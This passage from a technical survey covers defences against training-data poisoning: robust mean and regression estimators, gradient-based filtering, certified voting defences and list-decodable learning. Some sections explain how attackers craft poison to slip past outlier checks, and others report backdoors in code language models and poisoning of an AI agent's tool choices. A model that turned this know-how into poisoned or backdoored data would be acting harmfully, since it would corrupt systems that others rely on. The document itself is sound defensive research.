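The learner can also keep every point and look for weights that make the top eigenvalue small. The weights must add up to 1, and none may exceed 1/((1 − ε)n), which prevents the learner from putting all the weight on a few points. Equal weights on the surviving honest points satisfy these conditions, so a solution exists, and the certificate guarantees that any solution has an accurate weighted mean.

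This is almost a convex program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard methods solve reliably. It isn't quite one because the variance is measured from the weighted mean, which itself depends on the weights. Diakonikolas and Kane therefore hold the centre fixed at the current weighted mean, which makes the variance along any direction linear in the weights. When the variance along some direction is too large, this linear function separates the current weights from the good ones. The ellipsoid method uses many such separations to close in on a solution. This approach needs only the stability condition and takes polynomial time, but it is much slower than the filter in practice.

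Lai, Rao and Vempala's 2016 method estimates the mean by repeatedly halving the dimension. After down-weighting extreme points, it uses the ordinary mean in the half of the directions with the smallest variance, where poisoned points cannot have shifted it much, and repeats the procedure in the other half. A thousand dimensions take about ten rounds. For normal data under Huber contamination, the error has an extra factor of √(log d), so it grows slowly with the dimension d.

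A filter that examines one direction at a time may need many rounds if the adversary spreads the poison over many directions. For example, fifty clusters of 0.1% each, placed 31.6 units from μ in perpendicular directions, move the mean by 0.22 but raise the variance in each of those directions only to about 2. Quantum entropy scoring, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead scores each point against all the high-variance directions at once. It computes a matrix U that gives the most weight to the directions with the largest variance, and scores a point x by (x − m)ᵀU(x − m), where m is the sample mean. The filter then removes the highest-scoring points first.

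### Accuracy, sample size and the covariance

These efficient methods reach the following errors under strong contamination, according to Diakonikolas and Kane. The last two columns leave out constants and logarithmic factors in the sample size.

| Assumption about the honest data | Order of the error | Error at ε = 5% | Points needed for d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, known covariance | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.087 | d/ε² = 400,000 |
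| Known covariance, bounded fourth moment | ε^(3/4) | 0.106 | d/ε^(3/2) ≈ 89,000 |
| Covariance unknown but at most 1 in every direction | √ε | 0.224 | d/ε = 20,000 |

The sample sizes follow from the estimation error on clean data, √(d/n), which falls to ε at n = d/ε². The lower rows need fewer points because their targets are less precise. Lowering ε from 5% to 1% makes greater accuracy possible, but reaching it in the first row takes 10 million points.

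The filter depends on the learner knowing what variance to expect. If the honest data have a known covariance matrix Σ, the learner can multiply every point by Σ^(−1/2), which makes the variance 1 in every direction, and convert the answer back afterwards. If the learner underestimates the variance, honest data will exceed the threshold and the filter will keep deleting them. If the learner allows for too much variance, the filter can miss poison. When the variance is known only to be at most 1 in every direction, the 2017 paper sets the threshold at 9. If the true variance is 1, the filter then misses scattered poison centred up to 13 units from μ, which can move the mean by 0.65.

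A learner can estimate an unknown covariance robustly if the honest data are normally distributed. The same principle applies, but with higher moments. Poison that distorts the variances must distort the fourth moments even more, so the filter looks for a quadratic function of the data whose variance is too high. This takes on the order of d²/ε² points, or 400 million in the example, because a covariance matrix has about d²/2 separate entries.

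Knowing that μ has few non-zero coordinates reduces the amount of data needed. If at most k coordinates are non-zero, the method of Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues needs on the order of k² log(d)/ε² points, which grows only logarithmically with the dimension d. The method checks only the largest entries of the covariance matrix.

### Tests of the filter

Diakonikolas and colleagues ran the first experiments with the filter in 2017 on a laptop. They generated normal data in 100 to 400 dimensions, with a poisoned fraction ε of 10% and 10d/ε² points, which is 400,000 for d = 400. Part of the poison had a few large coordinates and the rest was harder to spot. They compared the filter with the plain mean, a simple distance check, the geometric median, a method that fits random subsamples and the dimension-halving method. For each estimate, they measured how much its error exceeded that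 of the mean of the honest points. This excess grew steadily with the dimension for the first four alternatives. Dimension halving did much better, and the filter did best, with almost the same error as the mean of the honest points.

The gap between the two best methods was larger for covariances. In tests with up to 100 dimensions and 5% of the data poisoned, the filter's excess error was about 0.0001 in the highest dimensions, while dimension halving's was between 0.1 and 2.

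They also tested the method on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. An earlier study had found that plotting these data along the two directions in which they vary most produces a picture resembling a map of Europe. Adding a small share of artificial points destroyed the picture, and a distance check did not restore it. The filter largely restored it but also removed some real people's data, mostly from eastern Europe and Turkey, which had only four people in the dataset. A method that discards whatever departs from the majority cannot distinguish a small group of genuine points from poison.

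With the cut-offs from the theory, the algorithm removed no outliers in many realistic cases. To get these results, the researchers adjusted the cut-off until the filter discarded between 0.5 and 1.5 times the expected share of poison. This adjustment requires a reasonable guess at ε.

The 2017 tests used about a thousand points per dimension. Real datasets often have far fewer, and Anderson and Phillips found that the original filter can then fail badly. They drew 500 points in 500 dimensions, 10% of them poisoned. The threshold of 1 + 3ε log(1/ε) is 1.69 at this level of contamination, but with as many dimensions as points, the top eigenvalue of clean data is already about 4. The filter therefore never meets its stopping condition and keeps deleting points until hardly any are left. Anderson and Phillips replaced the threshold with

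(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²

where t = 10 leaves a margin for chance. This allows for the spread that clean data show in small samples. The table gives average errors over five runs. The mean of the honest points alone would have an error of about 1.05 with 500 points and 1.67 with 200.

| Method | Error, 500 points | Error, 200 points | Seconds, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 2.47 | 2.74 | under 0.001 |
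| Filter, original threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 | 0.5 |
| Filter, new threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 | 0.2 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, original threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 | 2.7 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, new threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.7 |
| Dimension halving | 1.14 | 1.76 | 0.8 |
| Weights by gradient descent | 1.08 | 1.68 | 82 |
| Weights by semidefinite programming, new threshold | 1.17 | 1.67 | 1,183 |

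With the new threshold, the robust methods remove nearly all the error caused by the poisoned points. They cannot remove the sampling error, which is large here because there are few points per dimension. In further tests, the coordinate-wise and geometric medians did much worse than the filter, and at high levels of contamination they seemed to do worse than the plain mean, as in the worked example. When the adversary only deleted points, no method beat the plain mean.

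The basic filter did less well on real data. Anderson and Phillips collected 400 sentences that use "field" to mean farmland and 400 that use it to mean a branch of study. Four language models turned each use into a vector of 384 to 768 numbers. Anderson and Phillips then tried to estimate the average "farmland" vector when up to 45% of the vectors came from the other meaning. Quantum entropy scoring came very close to the mean of the "farmland" vectors for all four models. The basic filter did worse than taking no precautions, even when none of the data were poisoned. The true covariance of such vectors is unknown, and the researchers had only rescaled the data to give them the right total variance.

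Quantum entropy scoring succeeded here only when it stopped after removing twice as many points as were expected to be poisoned. Without this limit, it also did worse than the plain mean. Learners who do not know the covariance of their data would do well to set such a limit, although doing so again requires guessing ε. The shape of the honest data matters too. When the honest points came from three separate normal clusters, the filter's error rose sharply at high contamination, perhaps because it had discarded an entire cluster.

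### Accuracy that fast algorithms may not reach

Under strong contamination, the Tukey median has an error of order ε on normal data, while the filter's error is of order ε√log(1/ε). The extra factor arises when, for example, an adversary deletes the lowest 5% of clean points along one line and replaces them with poison 2.3 units above μ. This raises the mean by 0.22. The deletions lower the variance along the line, and the poison brings it back to exactly 1. The covariance matrix then matches that of clean data, so the filter removes nothing and returns the shifted mean. The unavoidable error against this adversary is 0.126, so a better estimator might have a considerably smaller error than the filter.

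The tampering still skews the data along that line. The learner could use third moments to find the line, but in 1,000 dimensions these have 167 million distinct entries. An adversary who accepts a smaller shift can make the third moments look normal too, then the fourth, and so on. Each further moment multiplies the number of entries by a factor that grows with d.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, turned this idea into a limit on a broad class of algorithms. A statistical query algorithm uses the data only through approximate averages, one per query, as the algorithms for confidence sets in the previous section do. The filter can also work this way. The proof uses data whose distribution is altered along one unknown direction and exactly normal in all others. In high dimensions, exponentially many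 directions are nearly at right angles to one another, and a single query is informative about only a few of them. A statistical query algorithm that achieves error of smaller order than ε√log(1/ε) therefore needs more than polynomial time.

The same paper gives an algorithm that reaches an error of order ε, using time and data of order d^(c√log(1/ε)) for some constant c. Under Huber contamination, the adversary cannot delete honest points to hide the added variance, so the limit doesn't apply, and a more elaborate filter achieves order ε in polynomial time. The loss is also modest in practice, because √log(1/ε) is only 1.7 at ε = 5% and 2.6 at 0.1%.

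Other problems have larger gaps. If the covariance of normal data is unknown but bounded, a number of points proportional to d is enough in principle to achieve an error of order ε. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a powerful family of convex programs needs nearly d² points to push the error below a certain multiple of √ε. For d = 1,000, that means millions of points rather than thousands. When only k coordinates of the mean are non-zero, about k log d points are enough in principle for a fixed accuracy, but statistical query algorithms need close to k². *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* lists other work that found similar gaps for covariance estimation and regression.

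These results don't prove that a fast and fully accurate algorithm is impossible, because each rules out only one class of methods, and some algorithms fall outside all of these classes. For example, if the hidden distribution takes only separate, exact values, lattice-based methods can find its direction with a number of points proportional to d, however many moments match. These methods fail with even a little noise in the data, so they don't help against realistic poison.

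*PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) extended the evidence to a wider class of tests, those that compare any low-degree polynomial of the data with a cut-off. If the hidden distribution matches the first m moments of a normal one, such tests need at least about d^(m/4) points. Results for narrower classes had suggested d^(m/2). The paper also constructs a test that succeeds with about d^(m/4) points on one such distribution, so the bound can't be raised for all of them. With m = 4 and d = 1,000, the two figures are 1,000 and 1,000,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The barrier therefore holds for the wider class, but the amount of data needed depends on the algorithms considered.

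## Fitting predictive models to poisoned data

A predictive model estimates an output from one or more inputs, such as the price of a house from its floor area. An adversary who poisons the training data can choose both the inputs and the outputs of the false points, and a strange input often does more damage than a strange output.

### Leverage points

Take nine honest points with inputs −4, −3, …, 4 and outputs equal to their inputs, so that they lie exactly on a line with slope 1. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, minimises the sum of the squared residuals. If an adversary adds a tenth point with input x₀ and output y₀, the fitted slope becomes

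(60 + 0.9x₀y₀) / (60 + 0.9x₀²)

A false point with input 25 and output 0 lowers the slope from 1 to 0.10. Its output is perfectly ordinary, and all the damage comes from its input. Statisticians call this a leverage point. The leverage of point i is

hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average input. It measures how far the fitted line moves at xᵢ when yᵢ rises by one unit. The false point has a leverage of 0.91, so the line passes close to it wherever the adversary puts it. No honest point has a leverage above 0.17.

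The false point therefore has a residual of only 2.2, while the honest points at ±3 and ±4 have residuals between 2.5 and 3.9. A learner who drops the worst-fitting point removes an honest one.

A robust loss such as Huber's does not solve this problem. In regression, a point pulls on the slope with a force of ψ(rᵢ) × xᵢ, where rᵢ is its residual. The loss caps ψ(rᵢ) but not xᵢ. For example, with the sum of absolute residuals, the regression counterpart of the median, each point pulls with a force equal to the size of its input. The sizes of the nine honest inputs add up to 20, so a single false point with an input of 25 outweighs them all, and the fitted slope is exactly 0, slightly worse than with least squares. The same loss works well against a false output at an ordinary input. If the tenth point has input 4 and output −21, least squares gives a slope of −0.21, while minimising the absolute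 residuals still gives exactly 1.

### Least trimmed squares and TRIM

Least trimmed squares chooses a line and a subset of a given size together, to make the sum of squared residuals on that subset as small as possible. In the example, the nine clean points lie exactly on a line, and no other nine points do, so the method recovers the slope of 1. But a learner cannot try every subset of a realistic dataset, since there are about 17 trillion ways to drop 10 points from just 100.

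In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) proposed a fast approximation called TRIM. Suppose the data contain n honest points and p poisoned ones.

1. Pick n of the n + p points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residuals of all n + p points under this fit.
3. Keep the n points with the smallest squared residuals and refit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

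Neither the selection nor the refitting can increase the loss, and the number of subsets is finite, so the procedure always stops, but it can stop at the wrong subset. In the example, nine of the ten possible starting subsets contain the false point. From each of these nine, TRIM ends with a subset that includes the false point and leaves out an honest point at 4 or −4, and the fitted slope is 0.09 or 0.05. TRIM keeps the false point because the first fit runs close to it, which makes its residual small.

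Starting from two random points instead of nine would help here, because both are honest 80% of the time and any two honest points give the right line. Like the random subsamples of the previous section, this fails for larger models, because with 167 inputs and 5% poison, only about one start in 5,500 has no poisoned points.

TRIM has a guarantee, which takes two steps to prove for plain least squares. The best subset contains at least n − p honest points. Its total squared error is no larger than that of the honest data under the honest fit, since the honest data are also a candidate. With α = p/n, the average squared error on the honest points in the subset is therefore at most 1/(1 − α) times what it would have been without poison, or 1.25 times for α = 20%. The guarantee applies only to the best subset, which TRIM may not find, and it does not bound the error on honest points outside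 that subset. Jagielski and colleagues argue that a large part of the honest data should resemble the whole, but the adversary influences which part TRIM keeps.

One study tested attacks and defences on loan, house-price and medical data, using 1,400 records from each and between 4% and 20% poison. Its strongest attack adjusts the false points step by step, usually both their inputs and outputs, in the direction that increases the model's error. This raised the mean squared error by a factor of up to 156. The medical model predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin. With 20% poison, the predictions of one version changed by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. With 8% poison, half of the predictions changed by about 75% or more.

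Standard robust methods did badly. In one test on house prices, the attack multiplied the error by 60, and switching to Huber's loss multiplied it by a further 3.3. Fitting many random subsamples left an error 4.7 times that of the clean model. TRIM's error was never more than 1% above the clean model's in any test, and was 6% below it in one. TRIM took about 0.02 seconds to run.

These results make TRIM look better than it is. The attackers targeted a model with no defence, so they did not try to exploit TRIM's weaknesses. TRIM was also given the true number of poisoned points. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) varied this number and found that TRIM's performance depends heavily on it. An estimate that is too low leaves poisoned points in the data, while one that is too high removes clean points and sometimes real structure with them.

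### Corruption that ignores the inputs

A leverage attack works because the adversary matches false outputs to chosen inputs. An adversary who cannot do this is far weaker. Under oblivious contamination, the data follow

y = x·β + z

where β holds the true coefficients and the corruption z is independent of the inputs x. A share α of the points is honest, with z = 0. (This α is the share of honest data, unlike the α in TRIM's guarantee.)

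The learner can then recover β exactly even if 90% or 99% of the outputs are false. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed and the learner tries some wrong coefficients b. The residual is x·(β − b) + z, and its two terms are independent, so they cancel exactly with probability zero. With the true coefficients, a share α of the residuals is exactly zero. So β is the only candidate that fits a fixed share of the data perfectly. This argument fails under strong contamination, because an adversary who controls most of the points can make them fit some other coefficients perfectly.

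*Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that fitting d coefficients in this setting takes far more data with the best known fast algorithms than with unlimited computing time. About d/α observations are enough when computing time is unlimited, while the fast algorithms need about d/α². For d = 100 and α = 1%, that is 10,000 observations against a million, ignoring constants.

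They prove that statistical query algorithms, which see the data only through approximate averages, need either more than polynomially many queries or averages as precise as √d/α² observations would give. In the example, √d/α² is 100,000, so the proof explains part of the gap. They conjecture that the true requirement is d/α². The gap exists only if the honest outputs are exact, because with ordinary measurement noise even a learner with unlimited computing time needs about d/α² observations.

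Oblivious contamination describes a faulty instrument that garbles outputs at random well enough, but not a poisoner who can read or write the inputs.

### Sever: filtering by gradients

Most modern models learn by following gradients. The gradient of a data point's loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, showing how a small change in that parameter would change the loss. Training normally stops where the gradients of all the points average to about zero.

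The learner can use gradients to detect harmful poison. Suppose a fraction ε of the points are poisoned, and the honest points have an average gradient of g at the parameters where training stopped. If g is close to zero, the poison has done little harm. Otherwise, the poisoned points must have canceled it for training to stop, so their average gradient is −g(1 − ε)/ε. With 1% poison, that is 99 times as large as g and points the opposite way. Harmful poison therefore produces abnormal variance in the gradients, even when the points themselves look normal.

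In the example with the false point at 25, each point's gradient with respect to the slope is its residual times its input, apart from the sign. This product is −54 for the false point and between 0 and 15 for each honest point, so the false point is easy to spot from its gradient, although no residual check could find it.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, turned this into a procedure that works with any model trained in this way. It applies the filter from the previous section to gradients instead of data points:

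1. Train the model on the current data.
2. Compute the gradient of each point's loss at the learned parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these centred gradients vary most.
4. Score each point by the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
5. If the scores are too high in total, remove points with the highest scores and return to step 1. Otherwise, return the model.

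The guarantee holds under strong contamination. If the honest gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction at every parameter setting, Sever stops at a point where the size of the true average gradient is at most of order σ√ε, regardless of the number of parameters. For a bowl-shaped loss, this means the model is close to the best one. For a neural network, it means only that training stopped near a point where it might also have stopped with clean data, and the model at that point need not be good.

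The theory can also assume unrealistic amounts of data. For linear regression, the theorem guarantees coefficients with an error of order √ε from about d⁵/ε² points. With 410 inputs and 10% poison, that is about 10¹⁵ points. One of the experiments had these dimensions and used 3,084 points.

Sever still did well in that experiment. The task was to predict how strongly molecules act on a protein, and the attacker tried to push every coefficient to zero. With 10% poison, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.23 on clean data and between 1.51 and 2.33 for the alternatives, which included discarding points with unusual inputs, large losses or large gradients. Most of the alternatives did worse than no defence because they mainly removed honest points.

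The second experiment used a spam filter trained on 4,137 emails from the energy company Enron. The attack, designed to get past outlier checks, came from *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). Trained on clean data, the filter misclassified 3% of emails. With 1% poison, Sever's error was at most 7.3% across all variants of the attack, while the alternatives' worst errors ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%.

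With 3% poison, Sever's error stayed below about 7% for 42 of the 48 attacks but rose as high as 13.5% for the other six. In those six, the spam filter classified some poisoned emails correctly at first, so their gradients and scores were zero. Their scores rose when the filter began to misclassify them, which happened only after Sever had removed other poisoned emails. Two rounds of removal were too few to eliminate them, but a third reduced the error to 7.4% or less for all six attacks.

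For these experiments, the researchers replaced the stopping rule with a fixed number of rounds and removed a fixed share of the data in each. They based that share on the true ε, so Sever had the same advantage as TRIM.

### Spectral signatures of a backdoor

Overall accuracy does not reveal a backdoor, but the poisoned examples may still leave a trace in the network's internal features. A neural network converts each input into a list of these features before assigning a label. Because the trigger determines the label in a backdoored network, the features must represent the trigger in some way.

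Tran, Li and Madry used this in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). They train a network on all the data, including the poison. For each label, they score the examples' feature vectors the way Sever scores gradients and remove the highest-scoring examples. Then they retrain the network. In their experiments, this removed most and often all of the poison, and brought the error on inputs with the trigger to within 1% of a clean network's.

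The method works only if the poisoned examples lie far enough from the honest ones in feature space. If a fraction q of a label's examples have features shifted by a distance D in one direction, the shift adds q(1 − q)D² to the variance in that direction. With 100 poisoned images out of 800, D must be about 3 standard deviations just to double the variance.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on these numbers, using poisoned images that had plausible labels and no visible trigger. The method was given the label the attack targeted and could flag 135 of the 800 images. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of image categories, and about half of them for only one pair. The features of the poisoned and clean images hardly differed.

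Later work adapted the method to models that write or analyse code. These models are vulnerable to backdoors. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. One refinement is to score examples along several directions of high variance instead of just the first. The first direction may reflect a harmless difference, such as two programming styles, while the backdoor shows up in the second or third. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) applies this version to the internal features of CodeT5, a language model for code. Quantum entropy scoring, from the previous section, also uses several directions.

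Human inspection does not reliably find poisoned data. According to *SAGE* (2026), 48 professional annotators who examined the results of 16 attacks missed more than 86% of the poisoned examples when the attacker had altered the examples but left their labels correct. *SAGE* also reports that none of five criteria for selecting clean images was precise enough on CIFAR-10, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

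### Attacks designed around the defence

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang asked how much damage an attacker can do who knows that the learner will remove outliers first. They considered five checks, each of which discards the most suspicious 5% of each class:

- distance from the average of the class,
- distance from that average along the line that joins the two class averages,
- loss under a model trained on all the data,
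- distance from the few directions that explain most of the variation in the data,
- distance from the fifth-nearest neighbour.

The attacker adds false points equal in number to 3% of the clean data and has to get them past whichever check the learner uses. Older attacks failed to get past such checks because their designers had not considered defences.

Placing many false points close together defeats three of the checks. Points in a tight cluster are one another's nearest neighbours. The cluster also helps determine the main directions of variation, and a model that fits one of its points fits them all, so their losses are low. Koh and colleagues studied attacks on two common linear classifiers, support vector machines and logistic regression. They proved that if the limits the checks impose stay fixed and form a convex region, an attacker can use copies of just two false points, one in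 each class, to produce any model that many different false points could produce.

The two checks based on class averages are harder to fool, because 3% of the data can't move an average very far if every point has to stay near it. The attacker therefore treats these checks as constraints and looks for the most harmful points that satisfy them. A direct search is slow, because each trial requires retraining the model. A faster version has two steps:

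1. Choose a "decoy" model that makes many errors on the test data but still fits the clean training data fairly well.
2. Find two permitted points, x₊ and x₋, that make the learner arrive at the decoy.

At the decoy's parameters, the clean data have some average gradient g. Training will stop there if the poison cancels it:

g + ε₊∇ℓ(x₊) + ε₋∇ℓ(x₋) = 0

Here ε₊ and ε₋ are the amounts of poison in each class, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of a point's loss. On the Enron data, this method reached 17% error in 27 seconds, while the direct search took 286 minutes.

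Whichever check the learner used, attacks with 3% poison raised the error from 3% to 24% for the Enron spam filter and from 12% to 29% for a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The nearest-neighbour and main-direction checks had almost no effect on the attacks. The one attack tried on handwritten 1s and 7s barely affected the error. On that data, the two classes are easy to separate, and earlier work had proved that the checks based on averages suffice at low contamination.

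These attackers knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. Real attackers may not, but a defence needs to hold up against one who does. Error rates measured against a fixed attack, as TRIM's were, are only lower bounds on the possible damage. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever somewhat more thoroughly, trying many settings of each attack and reporting the ones that did the most damage. They did not design an attack against Sever's own scoring rule, although Sever's theorem covers such an attack when its assumptions hold.

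The equation above also helps explain why Sever did better than the five checks. To control where training stops, an attacker has to cancel the gradient of the honest data, and Sever examines the gradients directly.

### Certificates from a vote

A certified defence gives a proven limit that holds for every attack of a given size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain one for classifiers of any kind by splitting the training data:

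1. Assign each training example to one of k parts by a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part.
3. Classify a new input by a vote among the k classifiers.

An adversary who inserts or deletes one example changes only one part, and so at most one vote. This limit depends on how examples are assigned to parts. If the learner cut a list into equal pieces, one inserted example could shift all the later ones and alter many parts.

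Suppose 51 classifiers vote on a picture, with 21 votes for cat, 16 for dog and 14 spread over other animals. Cat leads dog by 5, and switching a vote from cat to dog narrows the gap by 2. After two such switches, cat still wins by 19 to 18, but after a third, dog wins. So no attack with two insertions or deletions can change the answer. In general, the certificate is half the gap between the top two classes, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Altering an existing example counts as two changes to the data, a deletion and an insertion.

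The proof assumes nothing about the distribution of the honest data and doesn't need ε. It also applies when the learner has only the poisoned data. If the certificate computed from those data is two, and at most two changes separate them from the clean set, then the clean set would have produced the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger alone does not fool classifiers trained on clean data.

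Accuracy is lower because each classifier trains on only 1/k of the data. The table shows results from Levine and Feizi. The third column gives the attack size at which the vote is still both correct and certified for half of the test images.

| Training data | Parts | Certified insertions or deletions | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
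| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | none | 44.5% |
| German traffic signs, 39,209 images | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |

A certificate cannot exceed k/2, so large certificates need many parts. But with too many parts, the classifiers become so inaccurate that their votes spread across more classes and the gap shrinks. On CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network has well over 90% accuracy, protecting against nine false images, or 0.018% of the training set, lowers the learner's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

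The method loses much less accuracy if the adversary can change labels but not images. The learner can then use all the images, without their labels, to learn features, so each classifier needs only a few labels. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, this version certifies half of the test images against 392 changed labels and is 89.0% accurate on clean data.

Later methods get larger certificates from similar classifiers. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several classifiers, in a fixed pattern that limits which votes an adversary can change together. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting, in which every classifier chooses between the top two classes.

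In the example, suppose that 11 of the 14 classifiers that voted for other animals prefer cat to dog. Cat then wins the second round by 32 to 19, and the adversary needs seven changes to reverse the result. The adversary would also need at least seven changes to alter which classes reach the second round, if no other animal had more than 3 votes, so the certificate rises from two to six. The second round increased the share of test images with a correct and certified answer by up to about 5 percentage points. Combined with better-trained classifiers, it improved on the previous best results by 12 to 27 points in some settings.

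The original certificate assumes that a single poisoned example can always change a classifier's vote, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many changed labels each classifier can withstand, then finds the fewest changes that would overturn the ensemble's vote. If every classifier in the first example needed at least four changed labels to switch, overturning three votes would take at least 12 changes instead of 3.

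On CIFAR-10, their method with 10 parts certified up to 26.5% more label changes, in the median, than the older certificate with 1,000 parts. The older certificate could never certify more than five label changes with 10 parts. The new method's calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and it covers changed labels but not inserted examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues still describe partition methods as the state of the art for poisoning in general.

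The same tension between accuracy and protection arises with other kinds of data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies networks of linked items, where splitting the data also cuts the links. With 100 parts, accuracy on one standard dataset fell to just over 20%, but an improved training method brought it back to between 70% and 80%. When the adversary could change both labels and links, the learner could use only about 10 parts, and hardly any predictions could be certified safe against even one change.

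*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the vote to generated text. It certifies an AI agent's choice of software tools when 0.5% of the training data is poisoned. Training takes little more compute than usual, but running the model takes much more because every output requires answers from many models.

The accuracy lost by voting may be largely unavoidable. Wang and colleagues show that if their conjecture about the lethal dose of poison is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence when its classifiers learn from as few examples as possible. If a classifier needs 1,000 clean examples to get an input right, a dataset of 50,000 can be split into about 50 parts, which gives a certificate of at most 25. With a better learning method that needs only 100 examples, the same dataset can be split into 500 parts,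 which gives a certificate of up to 250.

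## Using knowledge of where the data came from

The methods described so far treat every data point as equally suspect, but learners often know something about where the data came from. They may know that a few readings come from an instrument nobody could have tampered with, or that a hundred reports come from the same account. Such knowledge can lower the minimum achievable error, and sometimes it makes learning possible even when most of the data is false.

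### When most of the data is poisoned

A learner might have 3,000 readings in three clusters of 1,000, centred at 0, 10 and 20, each with a standard deviation of 1, and know only that a third of the readings are honest. Each cluster looks exactly as honest data would, so the learner can't tell from the readings which one is honest. The answer 10 is wrong by 10 in two of the three cases, and the adversary can make the error as large as it likes by moving the clusters further apart. But the list "0, 10, 20" is certain to contain a good answer.

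In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied this approach, called list-decodable learning, for cases where the honest share α may be far below one half. The list can be short because each plausible centre must have a share α of the points around it. If the candidates are far enough apart that their clusters barely overlap, there can be only about 1/α of them. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, the best candidate on a list of roughly this length has an error of order √log(1/α) for normal data with standard deviation 1, and of order 1/√α if the learner can assume only a bounded variance. At α = 1%, these expressions equal about 2.1 and 10.

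The filter for high-dimensional data must change here because it measures distances from a centre that the poison now determines. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a "multi-filter" that, when the variance along some direction is too high, either removes points far from nearly all the others or divides the data into two overlapping sets. The overlap is wide enough that one of the sets keeps almost all the honest points, whichever side their centre is on. To limit the number of sets, the squared sizes of the two sets must add up to no more than the squared size of the original. Splitting the 3,000 readings into 1,000 and 2,000 satisfies this rule, since 1² + 2² is less than 3².

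A longer list can contain a more accurate answer. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normal data in any number of dimensions, an error of r requires a list of length exp(C·log²(1/α)/r²), where α is the fraction of honest data and C is a constant. If C were 1 and a third of the data were honest, an error of 0.5 would require about 125 candidates. Halving the error would raise that number to the fourth power, or about 240 million.

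### Choosing from the list with trusted data

One trusted reading of 9.4 is enough to choose 10 from the candidates 0, 10 and 20. Candidates that are closer together need more trusted data. If two are one standard deviation apart, it takes about 22 trusted readings to reduce the chance of picking the wrong one to 1%. Charikar and colleagues call combining a small verified sample with a large unverified one semi-verified learning. They expect about log m verified points to be enough for a list of m candidates, because each extra point reduces the chance of every possible mistake by a constant factor.

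The conversion also works in reverse. If k trusted points are enough to learn the answer, a learner with no trusted points can draw random groups of k points from the untrusted data and compute an answer from each. A group contains only honest points with probability α^k, so a list of about (1/α)^k answers probably includes a good one. For α = 1/3 and k = 5, that is 243 answers.

A few trusted points can provably replace thousands. With 1,000 dimensions and no other data, an error of 0.5 takes about 4,000 trusted points. By the formula of Chen, Compton and colleagues, again ignoring constants, about 19 would be enough to choose from the list of 125. However, their algorithm for producing such a list isn't yet practical, because it needs a number of untrusted points exponential in the list's length, here about 10⁵⁴.

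Most sources are neither fully trusted nor hopeless. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, assume that the learner knows, at least roughly, the probability that each point is corrupt. For a single normally distributed quantity, they prove that the best possible squared error is of order

min over t of [1/N(t) + t²]

where N(t) is the number of points with a corruption probability of at most t. A learner can reach this order by discarding every point above the best threshold t. Take 1,000 readings with a corruption rate of 1% and a million with a rate of 20%. The cleaner readings alone give an error of about 0.03, and using everything gives about 0.2, so the learner should ignore the million.

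The advice can change in high dimensions, where the first term becomes d/N(t). With d = 1,000, the small source alone gives an error of about 1, while both sources together still give about 0.2. The larger source is now worth using because 1,000 points are too few to estimate 1,000 numbers. Chaudhuri and colleagues' lower bound on the squared error is smaller than this by a factor of √d, so a method that weights the sources more finely might do better.

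### Many reports from each source

Suppose many phone users each send 100 reports on whether they accepted a certain spelling correction. The true acceptance rate is about 50%, and 5% of the users are dishonest. If the learner ignores who sent each report, two rates 0.053 apart can produce the same data, so the unavoidable error is 0.026.

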